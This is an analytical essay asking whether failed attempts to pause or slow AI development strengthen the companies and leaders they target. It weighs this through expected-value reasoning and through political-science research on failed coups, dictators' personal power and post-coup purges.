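# Whether failed attempts to halt AI development strengthen the forces they targeted

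## The claim and how it could be tested

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and company insiders have repeatedly tried to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them fear that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. Their opponents are people and organisations that want AI developed quickly and with few restrictions. Commentators often call these opponents accelerationists, though many of them do not use the word for themselves. Several attempts have failed, and a failed attempt may strengthen the side it was supposed to restrain. Entrenchment here means a lasting gain of this kind in control, allies, money or favourable rules.

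Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, set out a specific version of this worry in *Press Play To Continue*. The essay appeared on 31 March in the newsletter *Threading the Needle*. A week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centers, where companies train AI. The bill was one route to a pause, a temporary stop to the training of more capable systems. Leicht expected pause proposals to fail and to leave behind "a much worse environment of AI politics", partly because moderate politicians could easily prove themselves friendly to technology by condemning them. Leicht argued that even people who fear a catastrophe above all else should therefore oppose such proposals.

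### Three versions of the claim

A sentence like Leicht's can contain three different claims. The descriptive claim is that the targets of a failed attempt are stronger afterwards than before. The causal claim is that the failure made them stronger, so they would be weaker today if nobody had tried. The practical claim is that people can foresee this well enough to treat it as a reason not to try.

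Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Comparing the target before and after the attempt is enough to test the descriptive claim, but that claim may be true of a company that grew for unrelated reasons. The causal claim may be true in a single case because of bad luck, which wouldn't show that the next attempt would also strengthen its target.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the causal claim and come close to the practical one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top in 2023 and 2024 and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He added that it was clear even then that a backlash was "inevitable", though a single case is weak evidence for that.

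Landau-Taylor (2025) goes further in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, which argues that the people who warned about AI for two decades sped up its development and that this was "entirely predictable". Landau-Taylor reports raising the objection with leaders of the movement as early as 2013. Most of the essay's evidence, however, concerns warnings that successfully persuaded investors and founders that very capable AI was possible and would be powerful. Some of those people went on to fund DeepMind or to found OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies. Successful persuasion that backfires is a different mechanism from defeat, and only the essay's mention of the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive clearly bears on the effects of defeat.

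### Kinds of attempt, and what counts as failure

The attempts fall into four kinds. Insiders may try to remove a leader, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023 with its chief executive, Sam Altman. Campaigners and scientists may call publicly for a pause. The best-known call is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked AI companies to stop for six months. Legislators may propose laws, such as the data center moratorium. People inside the companies may also propose restraint. In July, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could throttle AI development. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes its models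 more capable.

The target is clear in the first three cases: a chief executive, the companies at the frontier, and the industry and its investors. It is less clear when companies ask for limits on themselves. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman favoured pacing development, while some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their firms needed outside help to keep AI safe. If the proposal fails, the firms and politicians that resisted it may benefit. Those who proposed it might benefit too, because they would keep both their freedom to build and a reputation for caution.

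An attempt fails if what its backers asked for has not happened by the date they set. If they set no date, it fails once the people who had to agree have refused or let the matter drop. When the attempt is to dismiss a leader, the result can be clear within days, because it depends on whether the leader is back in charge. The 2023 letter failed if the companies did not stop within the six months. A bill in the US Congress lapses when the two-year Congress ends, which for the data center moratorium means January 2027.

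Amodei's proposal has no such date. President Trump opposed a slowdown almost immediately, warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). But in November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Calling the proposal a failure in December 2026 means judging it after three months.

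A campaign's stated aim is a better test of failure than its supporters' private aims, because outsiders can check it without guessing what people wanted. Any other benefit of a lost campaign, such as a public that now takes the subject seriously, counts as an effect of failing. Two sources raise fair objections to relying on stated aims. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate about pausing AI on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. They had signed it as a compromise, to show support for one or another of the positions behind it. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to Leicht on the forum LessWrong, argues that a policy should be judged by whether it solves the problem, and that a modest law can pass without doing so.

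Four measures capture most of those effects:

- **Control** is the power to appoint and dismiss. In a company, it depends on who chooses the board and how many votes it takes to remove the chief executive.
- **Personnel** means the people in positions of influence, in companies and in government: which opponents left, and which allies replaced them.
- **Money** includes investment in the companies and political spending against regulation.
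- **Rules** range from statutes and executive orders to a company's own charter.

These measures can move in opposite directions. A chief executive may win back the job but lose allies on the board, and a strict bill's defeat may lead to a milder one that the industry also dislikes. Support for an embattled leader may fade within months, while a new law tends to stay in force, so each measure needs to be taken soon after the failure and again at least a year later.

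### Backfiring by success and backfiring by failure

A separate objection to pausing AI is about what happens if the attempt succeeds. Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause in some Western countries would drive research into illegal laboratories and countries that care less about safety. Belrose also warned of a sudden, dangerous jump in capabilities when the pause ended, because computer hardware would have kept improving during it.

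People still raise versions of this objection. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that states would have strong reasons to defect from a pause, and that an effective one would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Leicht's essay also raises the objection, alongside the prediction of failure. Leicht thinks any pause that Congress could realistically pass would apply only to the United States, and that the chips, capital and talent would regroup abroad, out of reach of democratic pressure.

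Belrose argues that a pause would backfire if campaigners won it, which would mean they should hope to lose. Leicht's claim about defeat is that losing is itself dangerous. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, and research on failed coups or failed bills can bear only on Leicht's.

### What would have happened anyway

The causal claim depends on what would have happened had nobody made the attempt. No one can observe that counterfactual, and the obvious substitute, a comparison with cases where there was no attempt, can mislead badly.

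*The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter from an econometrics textbook by Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, uses hospitals as an everyday example. A US survey in 2005 asked people to rate their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Those who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and those who had not averaged 2.07. The better explanation for this gap is that people who go to hospital are in worse health to begin with, not that hospitals make them ill. They may well be healthier than they would have been without treatment. The gap combines the effect of the hospital on those who went with the difference that would have existed between the groups even if nobody had gone. That second part, a selection effect, can be large enough to hide a real benefit completely.

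Attempts to slow AI are open to the same error, because people make them when AI is advancing fast. Axios traced the momentum for a slowdown in July 2026 to a summer of unsettling leaps in capabilities, and Amodei gave a similar reason in September. Companies advancing this fast will probably have more money and influence a year later whatever their critics do. Attempts are also more likely to fail against targets that are already strong. Both effects make failed attempts appear to strengthen their targets more than they do. The bias can also run the other way. If plotters inside a company wait until its leader is weak, a leader who survives may look no stronger than unchallenged peers, even though the attempt strengthened that leader.

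Leicht and *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* disagree partly about the counterfactual. The reply argues that a movement against AI is happening whether Leicht likes it or not, and that people worried about catastrophe should join it and try to steer it. Leicht agreed in the comments that the movement would arise either way, but was worried about damage to the standing of people who attach their concern about catastrophe to it without being able to change its demands. This narrows the dispute considerably, because if the movement was coming anyway, the campaigners' decision to join is responsible only for the extra harm it causes, not for the whole backlash against the movement.

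### When an attempt is worth the risk

Even a proven causal claim would not establish the practical one, because people often have good reason to try things that may fail and do harm. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, B the gain if it does, and C the net loss if it fails, with B and C each measured against not trying. The expected value of the attempt is then pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the attempt pays when

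p > C / (B + C).

Doctors have a rule of the same form. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, for a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis and has no further test to order. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), which equals H/(B + H). Here B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not.

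Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 10 units and failure does 3 units of harm through entrenchment. Suppose also that the failed attempt educates the public and recruits supporters, which raises the chance of a later success, also worth 10, by ten percentage points. That benefit is worth 1, so the net loss C is 3 − 1 = 2, and the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%. If failure instead lowers the later chance by ten points because it discredits the idea, C is 4 and the threshold rises to about 29%. If failure raises the later chance by thirty points or more, C is zero or negative, and any chance of success is enough.

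Even for someone who expects AI to cause human extinction, and so sets B very high, the threshold stays well above zero if failure makes a later success less likely. With B at 1,000 and C still at 2, the threshold would be 0.2%. But C would rise too, because the later success would also be worth 1,000. If failure lowers the chance of that success by ten percentage points, C is 3 + 100 = 103, and the threshold is a little over 9%. Raising the stakes further barely changes the threshold, so campaigners still have to ask whether failure helps or hurts the next attempt.

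The value of p is also disputed. In March, Leicht thought success was unlikely. After the November midterm elections, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that voters want a pause on AI itself (*The midterms weren't really about data centers*, 2026). Krueger may be right about voters, and Leicht may still be right about Congress, where most bills need sixty votes in the Senate.

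The rule does not account for any link between the probabilities and the outcomes. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic medical model works only if the two are independent, and in politics they may not be. An attempt that nearly succeeds may alarm its targets more than a hopeless one, or win more converts. The rule also omits results between success and failure, such as the weak American pause that Leicht fears. If B = 10 and C = 2 again, the chance of full success is 20%, and the weak pause does harm worth 5, then the attempt is still just worth making at a 10% chance of the weak pause, with an expected value of 0.1. At a 20% chance, the expected value falls to −0.2.

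C is the hard part to estimate. Researchers can reduce selection effects by studying attempts whose success or failure depended on chance. Jones and Olken did this in *Hit or Miss?* with assassination attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004, treating whether an attempt killed its target as partly a matter of luck. They found that successful assassinations of autocrats led to sustained moves toward democracy. But comparing successes with failures measures only the sum, B + C. To separate out C, researchers also need comparable cases in which nobody tried. AI has few such cases, because the attempts are recent and concern the same small group of companies. Coup attempts are far more numerous, and many rulers never faced one.

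## How surviving a coup attempt changes a ruler's power

Since 1950, rulers around the world have survived more than two hundred coup attempts, meaning illegal, open attempts by the military or other state insiders to remove them. Political scientists have also scored how much power each dictator held personally in each year. Researchers can use both records to compare a ruler before and after a failed attempt, and with other rulers who faced no attempt. *The Rush to Personalize* (2023), by Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin, does this for dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. On average, personal power grew much faster after a failed coup than in ordinary years.

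### What counts as a coup attempt

Failed coups are harder to document than successful ones, so findings about their effects depend on the quality of the list of attempts. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier datasets into 2,141 possible events, checked the doubtful ones against newspapers and other records, and ended with 457 attempts in 94 states. To qualify, an attempt must aim to unseat the chief executive, come from inside the state, break the law and go beyond planning. It need not cause any deaths, and the plotters can be civilians, as in Senegal in 1962, when Prime Minister Mamadou Dia led an attempt that failed because the army did not back him. A Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008 does not count because it was legal pressure.

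Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. This matters here because a ruler who invents a plot is usually already planning a crackdown, so counting invented plots would make failed coups seem to cause crackdowns that would have happened anyway.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. By this standard, 230 of the 457 attempts (50.3%) failed. These counts may change, because Powell and Thyne still update the list. In August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

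*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the other main list, Colpus, which records who the plotters were and what they wanted. It goes back to 1946 and separates coups meant to replace a whole regime from those meant only to change the leader. About half of the attempts on this list failed too. Nearly three-quarters of all the attempts took place in dictatorships, and serving members of the security forces took part in more than 96%.

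Timoneda and colleagues used both the Powell-Thyne and Colpus lists of failed coups and report a correlation of 0.701 between them, where 1 would mean the lists were identical. Their *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* covers 20,904 months of dictatorship, of which 139 contain a failed coup according to Powell and Thyne and 176 according to Colpus. If the correlation refers to those months, about 110 of them appear on both lists, and Colpus is missing a fifth of the Powell-Thyne failures while Powell-Thyne is missing more than a third of those in Colpus. Because the lists differ, a finding that holds on both is more convincing.

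Some of the disagreement concerns whether an event was a real coup attempt. The coup appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* rechecks the failed coups on the Powell-Thyne list under a stricter rule, which requires a serving member of the military and either a movement of troops or weapons or a public announcement that the ruler is gone. It also flags an attempt as possibly staged if the only evidence comes from the ruler and opponents accuse the ruler of arranging it to get rid of rivals. Because a staged coup results from a ruler's grab for power, any that remain in the data will exaggerate the effect of real failed coups on a ruler's power.

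### Scoring personal power

Personalism is the extent to which a ruler personally controls appointments, the security forces and the ruling party. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the score that Timoneda and colleagues use, from eight questions about each dictatorship in each year. Four concern the security forces:

- Does the ruler personally control the security apparatus?
- Has the ruler created a paramilitary force or guard loyal only to him?
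- Does he promote officers for loyalty, for instance from his own ethnic group, region or party?
- Does he have officers from other groups arrested or killed without trial?

The other four concern high office and the ruling party:

- Does the ruler alone control appointments to high office?
- Has he created a party to support him?
- Does he alone choose that party's executive committee?
- Is the committee absent, or does it merely approve what he has decided?

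A statistical model then combines the eight answers into one score between 0 and 1. Examiners use the same kind of model to estimate a pupil's ability from a set of answers. The average score across the whole sample is 0.48. The questions don't count quite equally, but if they did, changing one answer would move the score by about 0.125.

Researchers compute the score only once a year, on 1 January, but date coups by month. Timoneda and colleagues gave every month in a year the same score, so a coup in March may not show up in the score until the following January. Their monthly graphs therefore look more precise than the data. To address this, they reran the analysis on yearly data and got much the same results.

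### Before and after a failed coup

The average dictator's score rises by 0.06 in a year when he survives a coup attempt, more than six times the 0.009 rise in a year without one.

The main statistical test covers the three years before and after a failed coup. Its strictest version compares each ruler only with himself, which removes all fixed differences between rulers, such as being a monarch or a colonel. It also adjusts for military spending, oil income, economic growth and income per head. The estimated average score rises from 0.366 when the coup fails to 0.497 within 24 months. This 35.8% increase is equivalent to slightly more than one of the eight answers changing. The score levels off in the third year.

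The yearly analysis in the online appendix compares the two years before a coup attempt with the two years after and finds an average rise of 0.071 to 0.115, depending on the coup list and the adjustments used. These figures are smaller than the jump from 0.366 to 0.497 partly because they compare whole periods rather than a low point with a high point.

Comparing a ruler's power before and after a coup attempt can mislead if plotters strike when he is unusually weak, because he would tend to recover even without an attempt. The average score fell from 0.385 three years before the attempt to 0.36 one year before it, which suggests that some plotters did strike when the ruler was losing power. But a full recovery to 0.385 would account for only about 0.02 of the 0.13 rise, so this kind of rebound cannot explain much of it.

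Causation might also run the other way. Dictators who are grabbing power provoke their allies, who may attempt a coup to stop them. If so, personalism should already be rising before the coup. The appendix tests whether personalism scores are higher one, two or three years before a failed coup. The estimates lie between 0.012 and 0.037, and none is clearly different from zero. The estimates for past failed coups are larger, between 0.066 and 0.203, but those for coups two and three years earlier are imprecise and significant only at a lenient threshold.

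### A counterfactual made from other rulers

None of this shows directly what would have happened to the same rulers if nobody had tried to remove them. Timoneda and colleagues estimated this with synthetic control, a method that constructs the counterfactual for one case from a weighted mix of similar cases.

They began by picking 23 rulers who had survived at least one failed coup and had no successful coup within three years on either side of it. They lined these rulers up so that the failed coup always fell in month zero. As possible controls they took 39 rulers who faced a successful coup at some point but never a failed one. An algorithm then searched for weights on the controls that made their combined score track that of the survivors as closely as possible before month zero. The controls received a placebo, a made-up failed coup in month zero, and the researchers followed both groups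 forward. In general, if Y is the survivor's score in a given month and Y₁ to Yₙ are the scores of the controls, the estimated effect is

Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ),

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1.

In an invented example, a ruler scores 0.40 and then 0.38 in the two years before a failed coup. One control scores 0.50 and 0.48 in those years and another scores 0.30 and 0.28, so their average matches the ruler's score in both years. A year after the coup, the controls score 0.50 and 0.28, which average 0.39. If the ruler scores 0.45 that year, the estimated effect of the failed coup is the difference, 0.06.

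The real estimate after twelve months was also 0.06. Timoneda and colleagues also built separate synthetic controls for six rulers, including Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Houari Boumédiène in Algeria, and found that the survivors diverged from their controls after the coup attempts.

The main weakness is the choice of controls, who were rulers later removed by a coup. They were chosen because luck partly decides whether a coup succeeds, so they had probably run a similar risk to the rulers who survived one. Jones and Olken relied on the same kind of luck in their study of assassinations. But a ruler has no score after he falls, so the controls' scores must come from the years before their removal. These rulers may have fallen partly because they were unable to gather power, which would make the gap of 0.06 too large. It is equally possible that they were gathering power so fast that their allies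 removed them, which would make the gap too small. Rulers who ran a high risk of a coup but never faced one would have made a cleaner comparison.

The choice of survivors is a more serious problem because it leaves out any ruler whom a successful coup removed within three years of the failed one, and the failed attempt may have weakened those rulers. For example, *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) reports a failed attempt in Bolivia on 27 June 1981, five weeks before a successful coup. A sample that excludes such cases can show how much power survivors gain if they last, but it will overstate what a ruler who has just survived a coup attempt can expect. The before-and-after comparison has a milder form of the same flaw, since a ruler who falls soon after the attempt contributes only a few months of data.

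Still, the simple averages, the comparison of each ruler with himself and the synthetic control all point to a rise of roughly 0.06 to 0.1 within a year or two. These methods use the same scores and many of the same coups, so they don't confirm the result independently, but their agreement makes it unlikely that one odd modelling choice produced it.

### What a failed coup reveals

Timoneda and colleagues attribute the rise to what people learn from the attempt. A dictator governs through allies such as generals, ministers and party leaders. He would like to need them less, but their ability to remove him holds him back. Steps like replacing commanders or setting up a private guard are hard to hide, and in normal times they could trigger a coup. After a coup fails, that threat is weaker for a while, and the ruler has a chance to take steps that would have been too dangerous before the attempt.

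A ruler who survives a coup attempt learns that there is a threat inside his own circle. Losing office in a coup often means prison, exile or death, so he has a strong motive to protect himself.

A failed coup also helps the ruler learn who is loyal. Under a dictatorship everyone has reason to profess support, so the ruler can't easily tell sincere allies from frightened or ambitious ones. During a coup, senior people have to choose a side in public. Afterwards the ruler knows which officers and factions to remove, and he can use the attempt as a pretext against others who took no part.

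Insiders who stayed out of the plot also learn that they could have lost their positions along with the ruler if another faction had won. Many will now accept a stronger ruler and a smaller say for themselves rather than risk losing everything to a rival group.

Finally, a failed coup sometimes shows everyone how strong the ruler is. If loyal units fought off the plotters, other potential plotters will think their own chances are lower. But coups often fail through poor planning or bad luck, and surviving one of those doesn't show that the ruler is strong. Timoneda and colleagues therefore claim this effect only for some failed coups.

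The first kind of knowledge gives the ruler a reason to act but does not determine what he will do. A frightened ruler might share power with his allies to give them less cause to rebel. Timoneda and colleagues think this is usually a bad choice for him, because institutions that give his allies more power also make it easier for them to organise against him. They predict that he will seize power instead, because the other things the coup reveals leave his opponents exposed and his remaining allies compliant.

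To test the explanation, they looked at attacks that should reveal much less than a coup attempt. Assassins are usually few and often outsiders. They try to kill the ruler without taking over the state, so his allies' jobs are in less danger, and whether he survives is largely luck. If rulers simply used any attack as an excuse to take more power, personalism should also jump after a failed assassination. In the online appendix, personalism fell sharply after failed assassination attempts and then rose slowly. After the start of civil wars, which pit the regime against outside rebels, it dipped slightly and then recovered.

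These results count against the idea that rulers only need a pretext. They are weaker evidence about which kind of information matters, because a failed assassination differs from a failed coup in several ways. The theory also doesn't explain why personalism would fall after an assassination attempt, since it predicts only that personalism won't surge.

The results also limit how widely the argument applies. *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders* (Habtom, 2023) applied the same four reasons to the June 2023 mutiny by Russia's Wagner mercenary group, and suggested that President Vladimir Putin might now be harder to oust than ever. One of its precedents is Saddam Hussein's survival of the 1991 revolt, in which he lost control of most of Iraq's provinces, but that was a popular uprising, much closer to the start of a civil war than to a coup. The mutiny is also a doubtful case, because its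 leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, said that his men had marched in protest and not to overthrow the government.

### Where the gains appear and how long they last

The rise differs across the eight questions. The table gives the estimates from the online appendix for each. For a yes-or-no question, an estimate of 0.1 means that a yes became about ten percentage points more likely after a failed coup.

| What the ruler does | Powell-Thyne list | Colpus list | Clearly different from zero? |
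|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty | 0.160 | 0.235 | Yes |
| Purges the military | 0.076 | 0.160 | Yes |
| Controls the security apparatus | 0.098 | 0.087 | No |
| Creates a paramilitary force | 0.037 | 0.067 | Weakly, on Colpus only |
| Controls appointments to high office | 0.124 | 0.099 | Yes |
| Creates a support party | 0.066 | 0.072 | Weakly |
| Has a party executive that is absent or a rubber stamp | 0.057 | 0.016 | No |
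| Chooses the party executive | −0.002 | −0.031 | No |

Most of the change is in who gets promoted, who gets removed and who decides. The figures for loyalty are the largest, perhaps partly because that question has three possible answers and the others have two. Control of the party's executive committee hardly changes. When Timoneda and colleagues combined the four security questions into one score and the four party questions into another, only the security score rose clearly. It still rose when they excluded military purges, so the result does not simply reflect the arrest of the plotters. This pattern would make sense if rulers deal first with the people who just tried to remove them, since soldiers or police took part in almost every attempt. Appointments to high office are an important exception, because a ruler who controls them can reshape every other institution later.

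The long-run evidence is weaker. Over a ruler's whole time in office, the simple difference between the years before and after a failed coup is 0.124 on one list and 0.132 on the other, according to the appendix. Once the model accounts for economic conditions and dictators' tendency to accumulate power over time, the estimates drop to between 0.045 and 0.063, and most of them could be due to chance.

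That drop could mean that survivors lose what they gained, or that other rulers slowly catch up with them. The second explanation fits better, because the score levels off in the third year and stays high. If so, a failed coup mostly gives rulers power sooner, and many of them would have gained it anyway. Several extra years of nearly unchecked rule can do great harm, but this is a smaller effect than a permanent change, and it is weak evidence for entrenchment.

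### Do failed coups ever bring democracy?

Thyne and Powell, who built the first coup list, published the best-known result on the other side in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?* (2016). They argued that a failed coup shows a ruler that he may soon lose power. He can wait for the next attempt, or he can try to make his rule legitimate by opening up politics. Even a ruler who is not a democrat may prefer an election he might win to a coup he might not survive. In their data for 1950 to 2008, an autocracy was roughly twice as likely to become a democracy in a given year if it had had a failed coup in the previous three years. They conceded that the chance was still low and that bad outcomes were far more common.

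This could be true even if most survivors tighten their grip. Predictive Heuristics' blog post *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) points out that Thyne and Powell studied only autocracies and counted only moves to democracy, so an autocracy that became harsher after a coup was recorded as no change. The post offers this as an untested hunch about why studies of coups disagree, but the measure clearly has this gap. Failed coups might push a few rulers towards elections and many more towards personal rule, and a study that counts only new democracies would leave out the larger group.

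In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues doubted that coups do much to bring about democracy. In their data, published in 2016, 6% of failed coups led to democracy and 3% to a new dictatorship, while the old regime stayed in place after more than nine in ten. When they reran Thyne and Powell's tests and controlled for military rule, the democratising effect of coups did not hold up. Military regimes suffer many coups and are also more likely than other dictatorships to give way to democracy, so a test that ignores military rule will attribute to coups transitions that were likely anyway.

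Their own model tests successful coups alone and then all attempts together, but never failed attempts alone, so it provides only indirect evidence about failure. In a later reply to the political scientist Michael Miller, Derpanopoulos and colleagues also showed that the estimates depend on whether researchers compare each regime only with itself over time or compare successive regimes in the same country.

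A successful coup does not reliably lead to democracy. Among successful coups against dictatorships in the 2016 data, 56% of those during the Cold War and 50% of those since brought in a new dictatorship. The share that led to democracy within two years was 14% before 1990 and 40% afterwards. Since about half of all attempts succeed, a coup is worth the risk only if the gain from success is larger than the loss from failure. For plotters who want democracy, that gain is an average that includes the successful coups that only replace one dictator with another.

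Powell himself later re-examined the 13 transitions to democracy behind the claim about failed coups, working with Smith and Chacha. Six of them had also followed a recent successful coup. In five more, the ruler had lost office in some other way, as when Rafael Trujillo was assassinated in the Dominican Republic or mass protests drove out Marcos Pérez Jiménez in Venezuela. Zambia and Madagascar were the only cases where no ruler had been forced out.

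Madagascar is a poor example, because President Didier Ratsiraka had already lifted censorship and scheduled elections when armed men seized a radio station in July 1992. The men were also followers of a radical preacher, not soldiers or officials. Zambia is a better example. Deadly protests had pushed President Kenneth Kaunda to offer a referendum on one-party rule shortly before soldiers announced on 30 June 1990 that they had overthrown him. Crowds celebrated in the capital. After the coup failed, Kaunda dropped the referendum and went straight to a multiparty election, which he lost. Powell and colleagues accept that the failed coup probably played some part in this, though the protests had come first.

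In other cases, the transition to democracy began before the failed coup, whereas the theory requires the coup to come first. In Mali in July 1991, for example, officers tried to stop a handover to civilians that had followed a successful coup in March. Datasets record a transition when it is complete, often years after it began, so the failed coup appears to come before democracy and is included in statistical models as a possible cause. In a separate replication in 2017, Chin likewise found that some types of successful coup made democracy more likely, but failed coups did not.

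Powell and colleagues argue that a failed coup strengthens whatever course the ruler was already on, because exposing opponents helps a reformer as much as an autocrat. In September 2015, part of Burkina Faso's presidential guard tried to derail a planned election. The attempt's failure allowed parliament to dissolve the whole unit, and the election took place in November. Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi, who had made the country a one-party state in June 1982, used the failed coup that August to remove rivals and concentrate power further.

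Powell and colleagues agree with *The Rush to Personalize* about the mechanism but not the result. Timoneda and colleagues expect a failed coup in a dictatorship to usually produce a surge of personal power, while Powell and colleagues expect it to reinforce the ruler's existing course. Neither study settles the matter. Powell and colleagues chose most of their cases because democracy followed, which is a good way to expose false positives but can't show how often failed coups reinforce an existing course. Timoneda and colleagues report that average personalism was flat or slightly falling before the coup and rose afterwards, which looks like a change of direction. But a flat average may combine rulers who were gaining personal power with others who were giving it up. Researchers would have to group the failed coups by the ruler's direction beforehand and check whether reformers also began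 to gather power.

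## Purges after failed coups

A purge is the removal of suspected opponents from positions of power. It is usually the first thing outsiders notice after a ruler survives a coup attempt. It may involve executions or prison, but a demotion or a posting abroad can be enough to separate a rival from the troops or ministry that made him dangerous. Purges account for only part of the rise in rulers' personal power after failed coups, but they are the most direct way a failed attempt could strengthen its target, because they remove people who might have tried again and let the ruler choose their replacements.

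### The stages of a purge

In Sierra Leone, for example, soldiers attacked the residence of the country's leader, Siaka Stevens, on 23 March 1971. The army commander, Brigadier John Bangura, took charge of the coup and announced it on the radio while Stevens hid. Every officer now had to decide whom to obey. Soldiers from the Creole and Limba ethnic groups refused to follow the plotters. Then the army's third-in-command, Lieutenant Colonel Sam King, broadcast a denunciation of the coup, and other senior officers turned on Bangura and arrested him.

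When Stevens came out of hiding, he had evidence of his officers' loyalty that he could hardly have gathered in peacetime. Anyone who backed him while he was in hiding had taken a real risk, because the coup very nearly succeeded, so their support was much better evidence of loyalty than support offered after Bangura's arrest.

The government tried Bangura for treason and executed him in June. Stevens also removed officers from Bangura's ethnic group, the Temne, whether or not they had joined the plot. He had begun removing them the previous October, after several Temne ministers left to found an opposition party, and the coup gave him a much better excuse to continue.

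Stevens chose Joseph Momoh to lead the army. Momoh was a 34-year-old colonel and, like Stevens, a Limba, and he had passed Stevens intelligence during the coup attempt. When Stevens created a paramilitary force to counterbalance the army, Momoh did not object. He was loyal, and he had seen during the attempt that other senior officers also supported Stevens.

A leader who survives a coup attempt may remove a rival on an unrelated pretext. In Benin, President Mathieu Kérékou survived an attempt by a junior officer in January 1975. That June he had Major Michel Aikpé shot, supposedly for an affair with Kérékou's wife. Aikpé was the popular interior minister, and Kérékou was really worried that Aikpé's faction of officers might attempt a coup.

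### Which ministers lose their posts

Laure Bokobza and four colleagues tested whether such removals are typical in a 2022 article, using records of more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 dictatorships. They summarise the article in *The Morning After*, on the Journal of Politics blog. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt, or two to three more ministers than usual in a cabinet of 25.

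The extra risk fell mainly on ministers responsible for defence and diplomacy, and on senior figures such as vice presidents and deputy prime ministers. It was greater if they were new to the post or came from outside the dictator's party. Loyal, long-serving ministers with minor portfolios were no more likely to lose their posts than in any other year. This selectiveness is evidence that dictators were removing threats, not just reshuffling a government that had performed badly.

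Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, set out the method and tested how well the results held up. The country-level model is

P = φC + βX + α + λ + ε.

P is the share of ministers replaced in a given country and year. C is 1 if there was a failed coup and 0 if not, so φ is the estimated effect of a failed coup. X is the other measured influences, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. α differs by country and accounts for the country's permanent characteristics, such as a tendency for ministers to change often. λ differs by year and accounts for shocks common to all dictatorships.

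Oswald and colleagues reproduced the original figures exactly, and most of their alternative models gave similar results. But the effect was no longer statistically significant in one model that included every control plus measures of existing protection against coups, such as the number of paramilitary units. That may be partly because rulers build such protection in response to failed coups, in which case controlling for it removes some of the effect.

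They also ran the analysis with the estimated risk of a coup attempt in place of actual attempts. When they compared each leader only with himself at other times, higher risk was no longer clearly associated with more removals. The risk of a coup attempt may therefore not be enough on its own to produce a purge.

This is reasonably good evidence that failed coups cause removals, but the model can't rule out that a crisis in that country at that time provoked both the coup and the dismissals. The measure also counts every minister who is no longer in the cabinet, including any who chose to leave. It is similarly unclear which of the later departures from OpenAI were voluntary.

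### When rulers dare to purge

A ruler who feels threatened has the most reason to purge, but his rivals may strike before they lose their posts. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Officers refused to obey the replacement, and within 17 hours the army had seized the key state buildings and arrested Sharif.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, concludes that dictators purge when the threat of a coup is temporarily low. The argument rests on a simple model. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup by the ruler's powerful allies would succeed now, and p₂ the chance that one would succeed later if he left them alone. A purge of size c lowers the later chance to p₂/(1 + c), but it takes time to work, so the allies can still strike today with the chance p₁. They will tolerate the purge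 if waiting leaves them no worse off, which means

c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup by the ruler's allies would have a 10% chance of success today and, without a purge, a 30% chance next year. The ruler can choose a purge of c = 2, which holds next year's chance at 10%. His allies gain nothing by rebelling now, and their temporary weakness becomes lasting. If their chance is already 30% and will not rise, any purge gives them a reason to rebel at once. The ruler must also expect to gain more from the purge than he loses by it.

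To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. The data cover purges of people with access to armed force and leave out dismissals for incompetence or other non-political reasons. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule observed.

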